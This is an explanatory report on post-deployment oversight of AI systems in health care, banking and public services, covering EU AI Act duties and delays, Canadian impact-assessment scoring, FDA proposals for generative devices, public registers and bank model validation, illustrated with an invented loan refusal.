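# Practical mechanisms for overseeing deployed AI in health, finance and public services

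## What oversight after deployment means, and who is responsible for it

Oversight after deployment means keeping an AI system under control once an organisation starts using it on real cases. It includes knowing which systems are running, limiting what they may decide, checking their output, measuring whether they still work, and stopping them and repairing the damage when they don't. In health care, finance and public services, a wrong output can deprive someone of a treatment, a loan or a benefit the law entitles them to.

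The provider and the deployer do most of this work. The provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital, bank or benefits agency, uses the system. A reviewer is a member of the deployer's staff who checks what the system produces. A supervisor is a public authority that oversees the firms or agencies in a sector, such as a bank regulator or a medicines agency. The affected person is the patient, borrower or claimant whose case involved the system.

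On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) as the official US term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Outside the US government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, not existing systems such as loan-scoring programs.

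### Why approval before use is not enough

An approver examines one version of a system, on one set of data, at one date. US medical device law relies on this kind of examination. The Congressional Research Service points out in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device at a point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, but AI-enabled devices tend to change while in use.

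A system's accuracy can change even when its software doesn't, because accuracy depends on the people the system is used to assess. Suppose a credit-scoring system flags 80% of the applicants who would default, and also wrongly flags 10% of those who would repay. In a town where 100 of every 1,000 applicants would default, it flags 80 of them along with 90 who would repay, so nearly half its flags are right. In a town where only 20 in 1,000 would default, the same software flags 16 of them along with 98 who would repay, so about six in seven of its flags are wrong.

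Staff also affect how well a system works. A warning system receives different data in a hospital where nurses record temperatures every hour than in one where they do it once a shift, and a hurried reviewer catches fewer errors than one with time to look. Patterns in the old data can also stop holding when prices rise, an employer closes or a new disease arrives. This is called drift, a change over time in the data a system receives or in how those data relate to the outcome.

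Suppliers can also change generative systems and agents after selling them. Many of these systems run on the supplier's servers, so the supplier can replace the model without the hospital or bank installing anything. The deployer's test results then no longer describe the product it is using. EU legislators allowed for some of this by defining AI systems to include software that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

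### One loan application

In an invented example, a software firm (the provider) builds a credit score from the repayment records of salaried borrowers in large cities. Its instructions describe the score as a tool for small consumer loans. A regional bank in the EU (the deployer) buys it and decides that applicants who score 600 or more get their loan, while a loan officer (the reviewer) assesses everyone else. For the applicants the officer assesses, the bank has a human in the loop, meaning a person approves each decision before it takes effect. If the bank instead let the system refuse people by itself while an employee watched the refusals and could halt them, it would have a human on the loop.

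Marta, a self-employed hairdresser, applies for an €8,000 loan and scores 540, mostly because her income is irregular. The officer has her bank statements and about five minutes to decide. An officer with the authority and confidence to overrule the score might still approve the loan, but this one signs the refusal. As the affected person, Marta can ask for reasons and complain.

The bank's supervisor will probably never see Marta's application. The supervisor examines how the bank governs its lending, and may look more closely if complaints increase. The software firm won't see the application either, unless the bank sends back data. The firm knows how it built the score, the bank knows who applied, and Marta knows that her takings drop every January and recover by March, but none of them alone knows enough to notice that the score undervalues self-employed people as a group.

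### Predictive systems, generative systems and agents

The bank's score is a predictive system, one that turns inputs into a number or a category, such as the chance of default or the risk of sepsis. Predictive systems are the easiest to check because many of their predictions eventually prove right or wrong. But the evidence comes late and is incomplete. The bank will learn whether the people it lent to repaid, but it will never learn whether Marta would have. Similarly, when a hospital warning prompts early treatment and the patient stays well, the warning can look like a false alarm in the records.

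A generative system produces text, images or other content, such as a draft discharge letter or an answer to a question about benefits. Several answers may be acceptable, and the same question can produce different answers at different times, so someone competent usually has to read the output or design a test for it. The Congressional Research Service also mentions invented content, opaque training data and performance that may differ between environments. The FDA has three decades of experience with AI in devices but very little with generative AI. By its June 2026 count, it had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, apparently none of them generative.

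An agent carries out a series of actions through other software, such as making payments or changing records. A reviewer can throw away a bad draft letter, but by the time they see a payment to the wrong account, the money has already gone. Errors also add up, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a twenty-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time, if the errors are independent. Finding the mistake afterwards can mean piecing together the logs of several programs.

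In practice, one system may combine several kinds of AI. An AI agent at a benefits agency may use a generative model to read a claim and a predictive score to rate the risk of fraud, and the agency then needs checks suited to each. EU law now makes similar distinctions in one technical area, the rules on which types of system an outside certification body may assess. An annex added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives separate codes to machine learning, generative AI and emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", so a body qualified to assess image classifiers is not automatically qualified to assess agents.

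### The oversight loop

Oversight is a loop of six steps. A correction leads back to the first step because a corrected system is partly new. Suppose that a year after Marta's refusal, the bank reviews its figures again.

| Step | Who does it | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Know what is in use | The deployer keeps a list; the provider supplies the description | The bank's list gives the score's version and the loans it covers |
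| Set limits | The provider states the intended purpose; the deployer sets the working rules | Small consumer loans only; an officer sees every score under 600 |
| Observe | The deployer watches its own cases; the provider gathers experience from all its customers | Refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled in six months |
| Intervene | The reviewer overrules single outputs; the deployer suspends the system | The bank stops using the score for self-employed applicants |
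| Report | The deployer tells the provider and, for serious matters, the supervisor; affected persons complain | The bank sends the firm its figures and alerts the authority |
| Correct | The provider repairs the system; the deployer reopens past decisions; the supervisor can order action | The firm retrains the score; the bank looks again at Marta's refusal |

A gap early in the loop undermines the later steps. If the bank doesn't know which version it was running in March, it can't tell whether refusals rose because of an update or because the local economy worsened.

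The handover between provider and deployer is a weak point. A compliance adviser writing for IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, described deployers who treat oversight as "the vendor's job" and can't show how they use, monitor and log their own systems. This is one practitioner's experience with clients, and the adviser gives no count. But the mistake is easy to make because the provider wrote the manual, even though the provider can't see the deployer's applicants.

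### The legal basis in each sector

In health care, device law covers the AI product, and hospitals oversee how it is used. Most AI-enabled devices fall in the middle of the FDA's three risk classes, and their makers generally bring them to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The FDA has no authority over software for hospital administration, or over some software that advises clinicians and lets them check the basis for the advice. Oversight of those tools depends on the hospital's own committees and clinical leaders, and on its duty of care to patients. It is unclear whether the FDA has enough power over devices already in use. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told the agency to report on what legal changes, if any, it needs to oversee the devices' performance and patient safety after deployment.

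Bank supervisors hold a bank responsible for its risks and internal controls, including those around software it has bought, and US regulators also give guidance on how banks should manage their models. In public services, oversight rests on administrative law, most of which predates computers. An agency may make only the decisions a statute allows, it generally has to hear the person affected and give reasons, and a court can set the decision aside. Buying software doesn't transfer any of these duties to the seller, but it can make them harder to meet, because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a result. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview illustrates this difficulty with applications for public benefits.

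### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to all three sectors and regulates systems according to their risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are allowed but face the strictest requirements. Some other systems face only transparency requirements, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and the rest are largely unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other firms build products.

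A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product safety law requires an outside assessment of that product. Many medical devices fall into this second group.

For high-risk systems, the Act divides the work roughly as the loop does. The provider must run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment before sale, and correct it if it doesn't meet the Act's requirements. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign review to people with competence, training and authority, and make sure that any input data they control suits the purpose. They must also monitor the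 system, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend it if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. When a system listed in Annex III helps to make a decision about someone, the deployer must tell that person.

Banks that comply with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law have met the monitoring duty. Public authorities have an extra duty not to use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database when its registration is compulsory.

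A deployer can also become a provider. Under Article 25, as reproduced in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank loan applicants would take on all the provider's duties. The original supplier must then help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one. Suppliers of general-purpose tools therefore have an incentive to specify this.

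Most of these high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital rules. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the presidents of both signed the delay into law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for the listed uses.

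| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure of chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring (previously 2 August 2026) |
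| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

National authorities are responsible for most enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone enforces the rules for many systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both. A hospital or bank outside that group remains under national authorities, so a system's maker and its user may answer to different authorities.

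Legislators blamed the delay mainly on missing technical standards, and also on member states that were late in setting up their authorities. The standards matter because a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, it has to work out for itself what the Act's general wording requires. The two European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation. The new dates won't be postponed automatically if the standards are late again.

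EU banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only bought itself time. Raposo objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendment did not change this. That is largely right for deployers, since their duties in Article 26 stayed the same. But besides moving dates, the legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component and softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now support AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a given level.

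The delay also has a lasting effect because of an exemption for older systems. If a high-risk system is on the market before its duties start to apply, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. There are two exceptions: the bans still apply, and systems for public authorities must comply by 2030. Further copies of the same model share the exemption. Moving the start date for listed uses by sixteen months extends the exemption to every credit-scoring system that goes on sale in the meantime. The invented bank could buy one in November 2027 and run it for years outside the Act's high-risk rules, as long as the provider never significantly redesigns it, which gives both of them a reason to put off improvements.

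## Inventories, risk tiers and public registers

An organisation can only oversee the AI systems it knows it has, so oversight starts with an inventory, a list with one entry per system. In the EU, a bank can also use the list to work out which rules apply to each system. Because of the exemption for older systems, this depends on when the system went on the market and whether the provider has redesigned it since.

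### What an inventory contains and what it misses

An entry for the invented bank's credit score would give the provider and version, the loans the score covers, the data it receives, the manager responsible for it and the date of the last test. The questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) goes further and asks who developed a system, who configured it, and whether anyone customised an off-the-shelf product. The question about configuration matters because the bank, not the software firm, chose 600 as the passing score.

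An entry should also show what happens to the system's output. Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in active use and diagrammed each system's workflow. They found four degrees of human oversight, one more than they expected. In one, which they call "conditionally autonomous", some outputs take effect directly and the rest go to a person. The bank's score works this way, since an officer sees only the applicants under 600. An inventory form with a single yes-or-no box for human review could not record that only some outputs are reviewed.

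The staff who use a system usually know its purpose best, but they may not know how it was built. They also have a reason to understate its risk if a higher rating means more work. Canada makes a named senior official responsible for each assessment, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. It also advises departments to have people from several disciplines answer the questions together.

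Inventories easily miss AI features inside software bought for another purpose. Suppose a bank's document system gains a summarising tool in a routine update. Nobody fills in a form because the bank hasn't bought anything, and loan officers start reading summaries of bank statements instead of the statements themselves. Staff also adopt tools on their own. A loan officer with five minutes per file might paste an applicant's statements into a public chatbot, which no purchase record would show.

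Finding these uses takes several searches. The bank can go through its contracts and ask each supplier about AI features, check network records for traffic to AI services, and ask staff what they use. Asking staff works only if they don't expect to be punished for answering. Contract terms can also help. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to obtain every released version of proprietary components in their decision systems, and to keep the right to test them. A department with those rights can at least find out what changed in an update.

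### Tiering by list: the EU

Few organisations can examine every system on their list with equal care. Risk tiers determine how much oversight each system gets, and the EU, Canada and the FDA assign these tiers differently.

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk mainly by their use, through the list in Annex III. The list includes credit scoring, for example, but not systems for detecting financial fraud. Providers can usually check quickly whether a use is listed. But the list doesn't distinguish between degrees of harm within a use, so credit scoring for a €200 store card carries the same duties as credit scoring for a mortgage.

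The exemptions make the answer less certain. Under Article 6, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm because it only does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- improves work that a person has already finished;
- detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing a person's assessment;
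- prepares material for an assessment.

None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them. Marta's credit score therefore stays high-risk. Software that files her bank statements probably doesn't qualify as high-risk. A tool that summarises them for the officer is harder to classify, because it prepares material but also affects what the officer notices. The provider makes the initial judgement and must document its reasons.

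### Tiering by questionnaire: Canada

Canada's federal government scores each system instead. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. A department answers them at the start of design and again before launch, publishes the final result, and updates it on a schedule or when the system changes. Departments must complete the assessment even when the software only assists an officer who makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

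The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw score of at most 169 points. The mitigation questions have a separate maximum of 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more) may take 15% off its raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level. A system that scores 25% or less is at Level I, which means little or no impact. Level II starts at 26%, Level III at 51%, and Level IV, for the most serious effects, at 76%.

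The example below scores a hypothetical system that reads disability benefit applications and recommends to an officer whether to approve or refuse them. The maximum points are real, but the system's points are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Risk area | Maximum | Invented system | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | Serves disadvantaged people; under public scrutiny |
| System | 17 | 8 | An outside firm built and configured it |
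| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | Learned from past cases; hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 6 | Concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 33 | A wrong refusal can affect someone for years |
| Data | 55 | 30 | Uses personal data from several sources |
| Total | 169 | 98 | |

The raw score is 58% of the maximum. If the agency has 61 mitigation points, it gets no reduction and the system is at Level III. One more point, perhaps for an extra consultation, would reduce the score from 98 to 83.3, or 49%, and put the same system at Level II. In the 2023 text of the directive, the difference looks like this:

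| Duty | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may decide without direct human involvement | A person must decide |
| Public information | A notice in plain language | The notice, plus published documentation about the system |
| Staff training | Documentation | Documentation and completed courses |
| Approval to operate | None | The department's deputy head, its top official |

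At both levels the agency must also have outside experts review the system, and must publish at least a summary of their findings. At Level III it must explain each refusal to the applicant. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Under the May 2026 guidance, the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the impact level.

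A single mitigation point can remove the requirement that a person decide whether someone gets a disability benefit. The agency would have to reassess the system before removing the officer from the decision, and the answers about automation might then raise the score. Even so, a fixed cut-off is a strange way to determine whether a person must make that decision.

Because the points are added together, low scores for an easy project can also offset high scores for a serious decision. A system could receive every point for impact and for the type of decision, 60 in all, and still need about 26 more from the other areas to reach Level III. Data carry slightly more weight than impact. This makes some sense because bad data cause bad decisions, but a simple database does not reduce the harm to a person who wrongly loses a benefit.

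A clearer weakness is the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer is unknown. Some questions, such as whether the training data are biased, offer "unsure" as an answer. Others don't, including how long a decision's effects could last, so a department that has never looked into this would choose "brief". Not knowing about a risk can therefore put a system in a lower tier, although the rule also denies the department credit for safeguards it isn't sure about.

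The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance workload system, which predate the 2025 changes, give the system 30 points and place it in Level I, a low tier. The department therefore didn't need a peer review and didn't have to notify claimants. That may well be right for a tool that mostly sorts work, but the department that wanted the system also answered the assessment questions.

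### Tiering by two axes: the FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It contains 26 questions for the public and does not commit the agency to any action. On its web page for the paper, the agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether existing legal powers would cover the ideas in it.

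*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) places each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, in four steps: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz compares the grid with the established standard for device risk management, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The less a clinician oversees the function, the more likely an error is to reach the patient.

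A grid keeps the two considerations separate, whereas a total score combines them. In Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department is high, even though the software only provides information in both cases. Among systems that act by themselves, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

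The FDA would judge an output by what it does, whatever its wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words such as "should" or "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" might not make it less directive. A long conversation can also start with general information and end with instructions, so the FDA asks how to classify it. The FDA also counts both missed emergencies, which delay care, and unnecessary hospital referrals, which cause anxiety, waste staff time and eventually lead people to stop believing the tool.

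A function's place on the grid would determine how much evidence its maker needs. The proposed testing is based on how doctors qualify. Makers would first test the finished product, not just the underlying model, on prepared cases covering medical knowledge, safe behaviour, communication and performance for different groups of patients. They would then confirm the results in real or realistic conditions, for example through a shadow deployment, in which the device processes real cases but the people giving care do not see its output. A low-risk function might need only a check against past records, while a high-risk one might need a full clinical study.

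The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the product is monitored more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, has lobbied for this since 2024 and argues that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. Some failures are of that kind, but an earlier study would have caught others before they harmed patients. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar arrangements before but has been reluctant to go through with them.

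Many device makers build on a general-purpose model from another company and can't see how it was trained. The paper suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, which would consult it when reviewing a device that uses the model. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe.

In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that there were still no regulated generative devices on the market. Innolitics, however, points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to hold conversations, while fixed rules determine the medical content. Both accounts can be correct if a device counts as generative only when the model itself produces the medical output.

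### How people responded to the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the advice as widely varied. Much of the published criticism concerns what the grid leaves out. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each region of the grid would require or how the regions relate to its three existing device classes. Without that information, a maker can place its product on the grid but not know what to do next.

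The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two axes but finds the line between giving information and directing action so vague that two makers could classify similar products differently. The Chamber also objects to treating a tool as riskier merely because patients use it, and fears that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around them. It wants requirements to increase gradually with risk.

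The Canadian example supports the worry about boundaries, since an agency whose system scores one point too high for Level II has an obvious reason to lower the score. Requirements that rise gradually with the score would help with duties that come in degrees, such as the size of a study, but not with a duty to have a person decide, because that can't be required by degrees. For duties like that, a regulator has to draw a line and then check the systems that score just below it.

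Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing those who deliver care want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This is persuasive for the model itself, since no hospital can inspect its training. But a hospital knows whether it gave a specialist's tool to a general ward, which could change the tool's place on the grid.

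### What governments publish

A public register is an inventory that outsiders can read. Governments differ in what they publish and, most of all, in what they let agencies leave out.

The UK government records its algorithmic tools using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record has a short summary for the public and a longer section on the tool's data, role in decisions, risks and human review. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024 through policy rather than statute. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, and departments can withhold details on grounds such as national security. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, nearly a year after the government announced the requirement.

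The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022. It includes simple rule-based algorithms as well as AI, and participation was initially voluntary. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey in which 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems. Only about 5% of these were in the public register, so it greatly understated how much AI the organisations used. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

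US federal agencies, except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 20 inventories listing about 1,200 uses and found that 15 of the inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses. Some of that increase may come from better reporting, so the totals are a poor measure of how fast federal AI use is growing.

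The US inventory connects to actual duties through memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era memorandum. It defined AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such uses:

- test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment;
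- monitor it, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight;
- give affected people a way to appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public.

An agency that couldn't comply had to stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum listed uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including decisions on federal benefits, but officials could decide that a particular system fell outside the definition. For example, a benefits agency might argue that its fraud score is only one of several considerations and so not a "principal basis" for refusing anyone.

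The EU database will work differently because providers fill in most of it. They register listed high-risk systems before selling them. Public authorities must also register their own use, but private deployers don't have to. Marta could therefore look up the credit-scoring system, but the entry wouldn't tell her that her bank uses it. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. The duties for listed uses have been postponed to December 2027, so the number of entries doesn't yet measure whether providers comply.

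From the same date, some deployers will have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a listed high-risk system. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it could affect and harm, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must also send the result to the national authority. Only public authorities have to put a summary in the EU database, so the invented bank would have to assess the risks to borrowers like Marta but wouldn't have to show her the assessment.

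### Do registers make anyone accountable?

Supporters of public registers argue that officials take more care over a system when they have to describe it publicly, and that outsiders can challenge only the systems they know about. Critics usually object that hardly anyone reads the registers. A loan applicant, for example, is unlikely to search one before applying.

A register can work with few readers if they include journalists, lawyers and auditors who act on the public's behalf. Missing entries are a bigger problem than a small readership, because even an expert can't find a system that isn't listed. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that Britain's welfare department had found unequal outcomes between groups in a machine-learning system that checked benefit claims for fraud. Campaigners had obtained the evidence through freedom of information law, not from a register. Voluntary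 disclosure may not fill such gaps. Jorgensen and colleagues sent more than 80 invitations to collect their 20 cases, and kept organisations anonymous unless they asked to be named.

Self-classification is the more serious problem because it affects the duties that apply to a system as well as its inventory entry. A Canadian department answers its own questionnaire, a US agency decides whether its system is high-impact, and an EU provider judges whether an exemption applies. Each has less work if it chooses the lower tier. But each also knows its system best, and no supervisor has the staff to classify every system, so self-classification is probably unavoidable. A supervisor can still check a sample, concentrating on systems just below a threshold, and compare inventories with purchasing records. The Dutch and American audits show that such outside checks find gaps.

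There is much less evidence on whether registers or tiers improve decisions. In an earlier review of Canada's directive, stakeholders asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat for a public register and better assessments that were easier to find. They also asked it to examine whether the existing requirements were effective, which neither a count of entries nor a complete inventory can show.

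## Independent validation, audit and inspection

Validation is testing by people independent of the developers to find out whether a system works for its intended use in the place where the organisation uses it. Organisations need it because even a complete and correct inventory entry can describe a system that doesn't work. Independence matters because developers mostly test for the problems they thought of while building, and they often have a sale or a deadline that depends on the result.

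Banks have long experience with independent validation, audit and inspection. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, was already giving its examiners guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997.

### How a bank validates a model

Three US regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026. It describes good practice. The guidance doesn't apply to the invented EU bank that refused Marta, but its method is well suited to that bank's credit score.

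The validator first checks conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense for the job. This check covers the model's purpose and assumptions, the choice of data and the tests the developers ran. Marta's score came from the records of salaried city borrowers, while the bank also lends to farmers, hairdressers and seasonal workers in small towns. Before calculating anything, a validator can see that the firm's data contained few people whose income goes up and down for harmless reasons, so the score probably doesn't distinguish them from people in difficulty. When a model is too complicated to judge by its design, the regulators accept other evidence, such as measures of which inputs drive the result, or a comparison with a second model.

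The next step is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's output with what happened. Suppose the score predicts that 4% of borrowers scoring between 600 and 649 will default within a year. If the bank has lent to 500 of them, it should expect 20 defaults. The standard deviation from chance alone is √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4, so 23 defaults would be unremarkable. But 35 would be more than three standard deviations above the prediction, and the bank should suspect that the score underestimates defaults in this range. This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, but when a large employer closes, many may default together. The validator therefore also has to ask whether the extra defaults came from a flaw in the score or from unusual economic conditions that year.

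Refused applicants leave no repayment records. To learn about them, the bank can look at people who scored under 600 but whom an officer approved anyway, although the officers will have picked the ones who looked safest. Lending to a small random sample of applicants who score under 600 would give less biased evidence but cause some extra defaults.

These checks help only if someone acts on the findings. The regulators therefore ask for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. Standing is probably the hardest to arrange. A junior analyst can write a correct report on self-employed borrowers, and the lending department may still go on using the score because the revenue it brings in gives it more influence than the analyst.

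Validation generally comes before first use, but the guidance allows exceptions, for example when the business need is urgent. In such cases, the bank should tell users the model's limits and restrict its use or watch it more closely. The third part of validation is monitoring, which repeats the tests for as long as the model is in use.

### What the 2026 guidance changed

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, guidance from April 2011 that had set the standard for fifteen years. The regulators kept the main ideas but changed their scope and the consequences for banks that ignore them.

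| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All sizes, though the FDIC generally applied it only above $1 billion in assets | Mainly those above $30 billion; smaller ones if their models pose significant risk |
| Models | Quantitative methods in general | "Complex" quantitative methods; simple arithmetic and most rule-based software are out |
| Review | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose and risk call for |
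| Generative AI and agents | No mention, but a broad definition of "model" | Excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |
| Not following it | Examiners could criticise the bank | No supervisory criticism for this |

Supervisory criticism is a formal finding that a bank has to put something right. The regulators promise not to issue it for non-compliance with the guidance, but in a footnote they keep the power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds a word to the promise, saying that non-compliance "alone" won't bring criticism. An examiner who finds an unvalidated credit score at a large bank can therefore still object, but has to connect it to unsafe lending or a broken law, and that connection is easier to prove after losses have occurred.

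The exclusion covers only generative and agentic models. The guidance still applies to credit-scoring models that use ordinary machine learning. However, the OCC has withdrawn its more specific 1997 guidance on credit scoring, along with the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced this, said the agencies planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents. DefenseStorm (2026), a security firm that sells to banks, noted in mid-June that they hadn't done so. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned on 9 July, and there is no sign that it had appeared by early December. In November, however, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a non-binding framework aimed mainly at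 generative AI and agents.

### Arguments for and against the flexibility

Validation takes skilled people, and applying the same rule to every model uses their time on models that hardly matter. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, asked the government for a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach". *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also wants lighter oversight of low-risk AI.

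Leaving a model unused can also do harm. If a bank keeps an old fraud filter because a better one is stuck in validation, more customers lose money. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* treats this as the main change in thinking between 2011 and 2026. It also defends excluding generative AI and agents, arguing that they change too fast for any fixed framework and that banks' other risk management duties still apply to them.

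Opponents point out that the 2011 guidance was written because, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how many things would go wrong at once, and too few independent people challenged those models. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old framework fitted large language models badly and was slowing their use, but objects that the regulators put nothing in its place. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests its agents, and the bank has to guess which answer will satisfy them.

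Some politicians want stricter oversight instead. State attorneys general have asked Congress for tighter control of AI agents in finance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

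How much the change matters depends partly on how examiners behave. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that they already have tools for overseeing it. They also seem to be asking banks about AI. One source told Reuters that it comes up in every bank examination, though regulators aren't yet prescribing anything (The Daily Record, 2026). Even non-binding guidance can work, because banks usually follow it closely, as Schroeder (2026) points out in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*.

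But SR 26-2's promise of no criticism may weaken the validators inside the bank. Under the old guidance, an analyst whom the lending department ignored could warn that the examiner would criticize the bank. That threat gave junior staff some of the standing that effective challenge requires. SR 26-2 still calls for effective challenge but takes away much of that standing.

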